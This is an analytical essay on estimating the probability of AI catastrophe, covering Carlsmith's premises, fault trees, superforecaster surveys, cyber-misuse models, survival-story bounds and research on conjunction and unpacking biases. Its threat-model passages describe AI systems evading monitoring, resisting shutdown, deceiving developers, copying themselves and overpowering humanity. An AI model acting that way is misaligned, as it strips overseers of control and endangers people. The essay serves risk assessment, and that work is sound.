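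Carlsmith points out that forecasting the whole probability directly can hide how many separate things have to happen, and that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. In his reply to Soares, he imagines a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. That prediction requires several unlikely things, and a forecaster should consider them separately. He also thought that AI catastrophe requires at least two or three distinct things to happen, and that reasonable people can be unsure about them for different reasons.

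When steps share a cause, Carlsmith suggests making that cause a premise. A forecaster in 2015 could have started with the chance that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, then estimated his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't. The calculation with high-risk and low-risk worlds uses the same method. For AI, the possible shared causes Carlsmith named included a very sudden rise in AI abilities and general incompetence in the world's response. He saw less reason to think that the difficulty of alignment depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

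### When the list is of alternatives

The same reluctance to use extreme probabilities can make a total too high if the forecaster is listing alternatives. Suppose there are ten independent pathways to catastrophe and each has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

If the forecaster rates each of the ten pathways at 3% because 1% feels too confident, the total rises from 9.6% to 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26.3%. Few people could say whether an obscure pathway deserves 1% or 3%, but the choice nearly triples the total. A forecaster who wants a high number can also keep adding pathways.

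Shared causes can also make the estimate too high. If the same conditions tend to produce several pathways to catastrophe at once, the catastrophes are concentrated in fewer futures, and a calculation that assumes the pathways are independent gives too high a total probability.

The result therefore depends heavily on which outcome is broken into steps. Carlsmith had rewritten his argument as six points at which humanity could avoid catastrophe, but Soares objected that this didn't help. Any one of the six is enough for survival, so someone who gives each a 50% chance gets a survival probability of 63 in 64. Soares wanted survival broken into conditions that must all be met. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes safety seriously and is competent at it. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%,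 the probability of survival is 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of the three were missing. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing (an invented figure), its total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30% = 45.8%, about twice as high. Soares offered his numbers only as an illustration, but treating optional steps as required can exaggerate the danger as easily as hide it.

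### What superforecasters did with Carlsmith's argument

In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, to review Carlsmith's argument. Ten of them were also AI experts. According to Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, their survey included a question on the multiple-stage fallacy, which asked whether the product of their six answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

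The forecasters first worked alone. Then they discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group gave its final answers in May 2023. These are the medians:

| | Working alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| Serious failure | 30% | 25% |
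| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall estimate | 0.3% | 1% |

The product was about three times the overall estimate in September 2022 and about a fifth of it in the final answers. The final answers alone look like a clear case of the fallacy, but a bias that always makes the product too low can't explain the September 2022 result.

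Multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a lower number than the median forecaster's own answer, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. One says 90% and 20%, another says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% for both. Their own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

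A better check is to compare each forecaster's overall estimate with the product of that person's answers. In the 2022 round, 17 of the 21 gave a single, clear number for every question. For 13 of them, the overall estimate matched the product, allowing for rounding. Most of them had probably multiplied their answers to get the total, so we can't tell what they would have said if asked only for the total.

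Of the other four, one gave an overall estimate of 12%, below the 16% obtained by multiplying their steps. Another gave 5%, above a product of 2.8%, as we would expect from the fallacy. The remaining two gave 15% and 5%, while their products were only 0.4% and 0.007%. In both of these cases, the overall estimate was the same as the person's figure for disempowerment, which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. They may have answered the overall question on the same assumption. The survey therefore contains little clear evidence of the fallacy, but it was a poor test because the same people saw the steps and the total together. A stronger test would randomly assign people to estimate either the steps or the total, using questions whose answers will soon be known.

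The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential. That is six times their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's argument, but the 6% was conditional on AGI existing by 2070 and covered the period up to 2200. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the unconditional figure is roughly 6% × 40% = 2.4%. The extra 130 years could account for the rest of the gap, as could catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. The multiple-stage fallacy may also explain some of it, but we can't tell how much from these answers.

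The difference between the group's 1% and Carlsmith's 5% is mostly a real disagreement about AI. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and their medians imply about a 10% chance of a failure that does $1 trillion of damage, not far below his 13.5%. But they gave only a 5% chance that such a failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%, and a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%. That last estimate depends partly on ethical judgments about how good or bad a future run by AI systems would be, so a record of accurate forecasts is less relevant to it.

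## Combining many pathways in a fault tree

Carlsmith's six premises describe a single route to catastrophe, but there are others, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Engineers combine routes like these in a fault tree. They put the failure they want to avoid, called the top event, at the top and the events that could cause it below. Gates connect the levels, with an AND gate meaning that all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate meaning that any one of them is enough.

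### A small fault tree

Suppose the top event is that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and that this could happen in only two ways. The probabilities in this example are invented.

- AI catastrophe, if either pathway occurs (OR)
  - Loss of control, if all three events happen (AND)
    - A developer deploys a system with dangerous goals: 40%
    - Monitoring misses the problem: 10%
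    - Nobody manages to shut the system down: 10%
  - Engineered pandemic, if all three events happen (AND)
    - A group tries to make a pandemic pathogen with an AI system's help: 20%
    - The group gets past the safeguards (OR), by tricking the system (20%) or by stealing a copy that has none (10%)
    - Health agencies fail to contain the outbreak: 10%

The forecaster works upwards from the bottom. The group has two ways past the safeguards, so its chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. Multiplying under the AND gates gives the two pathways:

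- Loss of control: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4%
- Engineered pandemic: 0.2 × 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.56%

The OR gate at the top then gives 1 − 0.996 × 0.9944 = 0.96%. This assumes the events at the bottom of the tree are independent.

Engineers also look for minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every one of them is needed. This tree has three:

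| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dangerous system deployed, monitoring misses it, shutdown fails | 0.4% |
| Group attempts an attack, tricks the system, outbreak spreads | 0.4% |
| Group attempts an attack, steals a copy, outbreak spreads | 0.2% |

A group that both tricked the system and stole a copy could cause a catastrophe, but that set of events isn't minimal because either method alone would be enough. The three probabilities add up to 1.0%, slightly more than 0.96%, because the sum counts some futures more than once.

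Minimal cut sets help people decide what to fix. Both of the pandemic sets include an outbreak that health agencies fail to contain, so halving the chance of that failure would halve the risk from this pathway, to 0.28%. Halving the chance that the group tricks the system would lower the risk only to 0.38%, because the group could still steal a copy.

### Adding a shared cause

Monitoring and shutdown might not fail independently. Suppose the same safety team runs both, and there is a 5% chance that the developer dismisses the team to save money, causing both safeguards to fail. If each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing overall, each fails about 5.3% of the time when the developer keeps the team.

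With independent safeguards, the chance that both fail was 10% × 10% = 1%. It is now

5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% = 5.3%

The loss-of-control pathway rises from 0.4% to 2.1%, and the top event from 0.96% to 2.7%, even though each safeguard is as likely to fail as before. When several safeguards fail from a single cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Here it adds a minimal cut set with only two events, in which a developer deploys a dangerous system and has dismissed its safety team. That set has a probability of 0.4 × 5% = 2%, about three-quarters of the top event's probability.

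Common causes matter most when an estimate is low because several safeguards would all have to fail. A forecaster who multiplies four 10% chances of failure gets 1 in 10,000, but if a single cause has a 1% chance of defeating all four safeguards, the true probability is about 100 times higher.

### Running the tree forwards

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear plant, and follows what could happen next. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and event trees together to estimate the risk of a severe accident.

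For AI, the initiating event could be the deployment of the dangerous system. Monitoring then either catches the problem or misses it, and if it misses it, people either shut the system down or fail to. The probabilities below assume that the deployment has happened:

| Outcome | Independent safeguards | One safety team runs both |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches the problem | 90% | 90% |
| Monitoring misses it, but people shut the system down | 9% | 4.7% |
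| Both safeguards fail and catastrophe follows | 1% | 5.3% |

The fault tree left out the middle row because a near miss isn't a catastrophe, but people learn from near misses that something is wrong. With independent safeguards there are nine near misses for every catastrophe, and with a shared team there is slightly less than one. So Carlsmith's hope that smaller accidents would come first and give people time to react depends partly on whether safeguards tend to fail separately.

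### Trees without probabilities

An early fault tree for AI comes from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

- An AI that repeatedly improves itself can become superintelligent.
- People build an AI that can start this process.
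- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Most of the detail is further down the tree. For instance, the branch on unsafe goals has three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could fail (including that nobody tries) and two periods in which the failure could occur. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom of one branch. Several branches also have a catch-all for unforeseen possibilities.

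Barrett and Baum gave none of these events a probability. They considered many of the events highly uncertain and thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. They also marked where measures such as review boards for risky research could help, so the tree can guide action even without probabilities.

Some gates in the fault tree are labelled "AND/OR?" because it was unclear whether all the measures for keeping an AI's goals safe would have to fail or whether one failure would be enough. If two measures each have an independent 30% chance of failing, an AND gate gives 9% and an OR gate gives 51%. A forecaster who thought both gates equally likely would average these to get 30%.

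The same problem affects Barrett and Baum's description of containment. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence they require both. This kind of slip is easy to make in words, and anyone who put numbers into the tree would first have to settle whether one failure is enough or both are needed.

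The tree covers only AI that improves itself and seizes control, so it leaves out a lot, including people using AI to make weapons. The authors also assumed in the model that loss of human control isn't a catastrophe in itself, although they didn't commit to that view.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project also mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about advanced AI, and how they are linked, in software that can accept probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a probabilistic model based on Carlsmith's report, so it concentrates on misaligned AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers a wider range. It describes step-by-step pathways for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and gradual loss of control, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

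### Rough bands for likelihood

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't work for modern AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that its designers never put in the fault tree, and its behaviour can change with each new release. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

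They therefore replace exact probabilities with wide bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools and access it has, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the suggested formula for likelihood is

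P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Probability bands avoid false precision, but multiplying them compounds their uncertainty. If an assessor puts these three probabilities at 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold range. The formula also fits misuse better than it fits a system that causes harm by itself.

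Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook for applying their method to a particular AI system. Users supply the numbers, and the workbook combines them into a report card for that system, not an estimate of the chance that AI in general causes a catastrophe. Searching a system's properties for hazards is a good way to find risks that nobody has discussed, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

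### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The most detailed calculations so far are about crime. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their collaborators built nine models of cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate expected damage in dollars per year for each type of attack:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

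The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

In an invented example, 50 gangs each make four attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Expected annual damage is 50 × 4 × 10% × $2 million = $40 million. If AI raises the figures to 60 gangs, five attempts, 15% and $2.5 million, the damage nearly triples to $112.5 million, even though no input rises by more than half.

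The numbers in the real models have three main sources. For attacks without AI, the researchers used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For the effect of AI on one of the nine attack types, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change if an AI system could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two standard hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They did this in two rounds, with a discussion between them. Language models simulating experts produced estimates at scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values.

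A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which gave a spread of possible damages as well as an average. In seven of the nine models, AI available at the time raised the expected damage. In some of those, AI mainly helped attackers do more, and in others it mainly made their attacks more effective.

The estimates are least reliable for quantities that have no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do. The human experts disagreed much more about these than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The language models generally predicted smaller increases than the experts and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Nobody knows the right answers, so these differences don't show that the models are more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

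Murray and colleagues intend the method to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they don't claim that it suits harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption of the job market. The cyber models cover only economic damage from a selected list of attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

### What the modellers still dispute

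Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of such models. Nobody at the workshop could say how many scenarios are enough. If the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger, their total is a lower bound. A lower bound is still useful for comparing two defences, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, where researchers have good lists of attackers' methods. For loss of control, there are no historical cases from which to build such a list.

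Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model can represent the world better, but it needs data that often don't exist. Adding inputs also quickly increases the number of pairs that might be correlated, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Treating inputs as independent could matter more than any single probability, given how much one shared safety team changed the result of the small fault tree.

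Nobody has found a way to check how accurate these models are for catastrophes. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the events that matter most for AI haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test how much the answer changes when they change an input, and whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues accept that such tests can reveal an unstable model but can't show that a stable one is accurate.

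Validation is difficult even for cybercrime. Reports of damage vary widely between sources, and records of software flaws rarely show whether AI helped an attacker. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, it will also be harder to find a baseline of attacks made without AI.

Many participants favoured building several models with different structures and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give very different figures for expected damage but agree on which defence would help most, and that agreement could be enough for a decision. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same experts, or on language models trained on the same text. Some participants wanted to test language models as a cheap supplement to scarce experts, while others worried about using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems.

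### Is catastrophe the default?

A fault tree lists ways to reach catastrophe, so any future that nobody lists counts as safe. Soares (2022) assumes the opposite in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misaligned AI, not misuse. Some people had wondered how he could be so sure that a long series of unlikely events would end in disaster, and he answered that it is survival that requires such a series.

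He listed many things that have to go right. There has to be some way to use AGI to prevent a catastrophe, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and their staff must not leak the technology. Either one organisation needs a lead of several years, or every organisation able to build AGI has to be very cautious. If there were ten such organisations, each with an independent 90% chance of being cautious, the chance of all ten being cautious would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

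Switching the question from catastrophe to survival doesn't change the answer by itself. We can turn any fault tree into one for survival by replacing each event with its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates. With the same inputs, the probabilities of the two top events add up to 100%. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about the gates. Soares thinks that many failures are each nearly enough to cause ruin, while Carlsmith thinks that several have to happen together.

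Soares had warned others about multiplying many steps, and he expected readers to accuse him of the same mistake in reverse. He conceded that his requirements are correlated because they all depend on humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. He also accepted that listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

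This concession makes the length of the list much less important. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, and almost no chance that it survives otherwise. The probability of survival is then about 10%, whether the list has five items or fifty. If the chance of competence were 50%, the probability of survival would be about 50%. Soares's confidence depends mainly on his low opinion of how institutions behave, and his main example is the US government's response to COVID-19. That is one case, and governments have handled other dangers better, but he is right that a warning doesn't guarantee a sensible reaction.

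Soares also acknowledged that some items can make up for others. For example, very good technical solutions might reduce the need for coordination between companies.

A reader who writes as titotal objected that Soares's list relies on an unstated premise, that a misaligned AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. The reader added that an AI might do things people don't want without causing extinction. In fault-tree terms, the list is missing an AND gate, because catastrophe requires a misaligned system to be deployed and to win. If alignment has a 90% chance of failing and the AI then has a 50% chance of winning, the risk is 45%.

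Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is far from any natural limit. People never evolved to do science, and most can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. In the board game Go, a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero went well beyond 2,500 years of human knowledge of the game after about three days of playing against itself.

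This is good evidence that AI can become much better than people at difficult reasoning. It is weaker evidence about a takeover. Bensinger partly acknowledged this when he said that Go doesn't prove the same for work that depends on physical data. Go players start with equal resources, but a newly deployed AI would have few of its own and would face people who control the factories, armies and power supply. The chance that it wins anyway needs its own reasoned estimate, like every other step.

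### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin with survival, but their calculation has a different structure. They describe four main ways that humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
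- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Any one of the four ways to survive is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. Each probability assumes that the ways listed before it have failed. For someone who gives each a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If survival instead depended on all four, as it depends on all of Soares's requirements, the same inputs would give a risk of 93.75%.

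The paper works through several imaginary people's estimates. The last column is the chance that humanity is destroyed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
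| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper's discussion of these figures contains two slips. It gives a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for someone who assigns each story a probability between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴ = 32%. It also describes the strong optimist as thinking survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

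The authors conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%, because they see serious obstacles to all four stories. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs at least a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight, if neither plateau happens, to keep the risk at 5% or below. This shows what an optimist has to believe, but not that the belief is wrong. Someone who gave the plateaus 80% and the other two stories together 90% would get a risk of 2%.

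Recent progress in AI makes a technical plateau less likely. If the moderate optimist ruled it out and changed nothing else, the risk would double to 12.5%.

These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and Carlsmith stopped at 2070. Their case against oversight relies on that long horizon. Even if the risk of a fatal oversight failure were only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. They also count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not political control by AI that leaves people free in their personal lives.

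The four stories can affect one another. In one of the paper's examples, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Better oversight made a ban less likely, so a forecaster who treated the two as independent would overestimate how much the safety system helped.

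Soares's list fits inside this structure. Most of his requirements concern whether developers can build a safe system in time, so they are mainly conditions for the alignment story. Someone could accept all of them and still expect a ban to save humanity. Soares would have to argue separately that a ban is unlikely, and his low opinion of governments suggests he would make that argument.

### An upper and a lower limit

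Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the survival-story approach as reversing the usual reasoning. People who use it assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for things that could prevent this, whereas most people assume that humanity will survive and look for things that could destroy it.

The philosopher Leonard Dung noticed that both approaches will miss some routes, so listing routes to destruction makes the estimated risk too low and listing routes to survival makes it too high. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many powerful AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People aren't overseeing these systems in any normal sense, so the story doesn't fit well under oversight.

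Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed to add it as a fifth story and accepted that, in principle, their method gives an upper bound, but they doubted that the overestimate is large. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is never complete, but a friend who doesn't come usually has one of the obvious reasons. This comparison makes their method look better than it should, because people know from experience why friends miss parties and have no such experience of civilisations living with superintelligent AI.

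Dung recommends using both approaches together. Suppose a forecaster's routes to destruction add up to 5% and the routes to survival add up to 60%. The risk is then between 5% and 40%, and the remaining 35% covers futures that the forecaster hasn't described. If the two totals came to more than 100%, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. The bounds are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them, so a forecaster who overestimates the chance that alignment succeeds will get an upper bound that is too low.

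An "everything else" branch would make the list nominally complete, but Dung doesn't think it would solve the problem, because people can't estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't imagined. He thinks the way to narrow the range is to describe more scenarios in concrete detail.

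## How describing scenarios changes their judged probability

If more concrete scenarios can narrow the range, as Dung suggests, forecasters need to know how describing a scenario affects their own judgement. People often change their estimate of an event's probability when somebody describes the event differently, even without adding any facts. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with questions about politics, disease and broken-down cars. Extra detail can raise or lower an estimate.

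### A story that seems likelier than its ending

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports probability estimates from 115 participants in a July 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

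These estimates are inconsistent. Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so adding the invasion cannot raise the probability. Yet the analysts who read about the invasion gave a figure more than three times as high. This error, judging a detailed event more probable than a less detailed event that contains it, is called the conjunction fallacy. No individual analyst contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version.

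Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other outcomes, including one they gave to 245 Canadian students:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended (analysts) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (analysts) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

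The suspension is hard to imagine without a reason, and an invasion of Poland provides one. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because people who imagine a large fall in consumption already think of high prices.

Another of their experiments shows how much the causal link matters. They told students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. When the second option instead said that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that Mr G., a man with no connection to him, was over 55, only 29% made the mistake.

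Tversky and Kahneman also tested bets that didn't mention probability, to address the objection that people misread questions about probability, perhaps by taking "probable" to mean "plausible". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green roll at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Even so, 65% of 125 students chose the longer sequence, which looked more typical of a mostly green die.

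These experiments show that a plausible cause can make an outcome seem more probable, even to professional forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce the error, so the results don't measure how common it is. A detailed account of an AI system that deceives its developers, copies itself and kills everyone could likewise make extinction seem more probable to a reader who had given it little thought.

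### Judging a story whole or multiplying its steps

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people who hear about a cause and its effect find it easiest to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and this judgment raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Suppose (with invented figures) that an invasion of Poland has a 2% chance of happening and would have a 20% chance of leading to a suspension of relations. The chance of both is 0.4%, but a reader who is thinking about the 20% will probably guess higher.

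Some students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey were over 55 and had also had a heart attack. Those who committed the conjunction fallacy gave an average of 45%. A separate group, asked only about the men over 55, estimated that 59% of them had had a heart attack. So the students who made the error weren't simply answering this easier question, though it may have influenced them.

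In the original version of the survey question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one, even though the second group includes the first. When students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, 31% made this error. Asking for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage reduced the error rate to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%.

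Carlsmith's method helps prevent overestimates of detailed scenarios because it requires a separate probability for each step. A forecaster who has written down 65%, 80% and 40% for the first three premises can't give all three together more than 40%. But multiplying the steps can also make the estimate too low, an error called the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a true conditional probability of 80%, so the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 33%. Someone who finds the story convincing might judge it 60% likely, nearly twice the true figure. If the same person cautiously rated each step at 65%, the product would be 12%, about a third of the true figure. A forecaster who got both 60% and 12% would know that something was wrong but not which number to change.

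Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a catastrophe that requires four steps of about 56% each has a probability of 9.6%, and so does one that could happen through any of ten independent pathways of 1% each. The first makes a much better story, so someone who relies on stories will probably worry about it more.

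### Support theory

A description can become more detailed without changing the event it covers, whereas in the conjunction fallacy the added detail makes the event narrower. For example, "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from a natural cause", but people give it a higher probability. Psychologists call adding this kind of detail unpacking, and they call the resulting change in the estimate the unpacking effect.

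Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, its support, written s. The judged probability that hypothesis H is true rather than its alternative A is

judged P = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

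Suppose H is "AI causes a catastrophe by 2050" and A is "it does not". A reader finds some evidence for H and much more for A, giving H a support of 2 and A a support of 18 (all figures here are invented). The reader's judged probability of H is 2 ÷ (2 + 18) = 10%.

Now someone spells out H as "AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control, an engineered pandemic or some other route". The reader may remember a route they had forgotten, or take the named ones more seriously. If the three parts have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the total for H is 3.5, and the judged probability rises to 3.5 ÷ 21.5 = 16%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

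Spelling out the alternative lowers the judged probability of catastrophe. If a list of ways to avoid catastrophe (a technical plateau, a ban, successful alignment and so on) raises the support for A from 18 to 28, while H is not spelled out and its support stays at 2, the judged probability falls from 10% to 2 ÷ 30 = 6.7%. With both sides spelled out, it is 3.5 ÷ 31.5 = 11%, close to the original 10%.

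This complicates Dung's proposal to estimate a lower limit on the risk by listing routes to destruction, and an upper limit by listing routes to survival. According to support theory, people judge an outcome more probable when routes to it are listed. This inflation could exceed the probability of the routes left off the list, putting the supposed lower limit above the true risk or the upper limit below it.

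The effect is usually larger when people estimate the parts separately and then add them up. Suppose one of three equally likely suspects committed a crime. Someone judging the first suspect compares that person with a vague "someone else". *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) explains that, under support theory, lumping the alternatives together like this reduces their support, meaning the strength of the evidence people see for them. If each suspect alone has a support of 1, but the other two together have 1.5 instead of 2, the first suspect's judged probability is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%. Judging all three suspects this way gives a total of 120%.

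Tversky and Koehler called this pattern subadditivity, meaning that the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole. Doctors show it too. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) cites a study in which physicians estimated the chances of several possible outcomes for a patient with heart disease, and their estimates added up to 164% on average.

In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory to separate the effect of spelling an event out from the effect of judging its parts one at a time. In the original version, "loss of control, an engineered pandemic or some other route" had exactly as much support as its three parts judged separately. The extended version allows it to have less:

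s(packed event) ≤ s(event spelled out) ≤ sum of the supports of its parts

In the AI example, the spelled-out event might have a support of 2.8, between the packed event's 2 and the parts' combined 3.5. A single estimate would then be 2.8 ÷ 20.8 = 13%. So a forecaster who reads a list of pathways and gives one overall number should inflate the probability less than one who rates every pathway and adds up the results.

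Rottenstreich and Tversky found that people gave "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a higher probability than "homicide". People also thought a trial more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to end without a guilty verdict, probably because some had forgotten that juries can fail to agree. But spelling out an event did not reliably raise its judged probability even in their own work, where they predicted an increase three times and observed it twice.

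### Causes that are missing from the list

Every fault tree needs an "all other causes" branch for routes that nobody has listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) tested whether people notice when large parts of a tree are missing, and showed that they estimate the probability of the "all other causes" branch badly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment and its results in *Facts vs. Fears*.

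The tree showed reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Other participants saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. Their instructions said the listed causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

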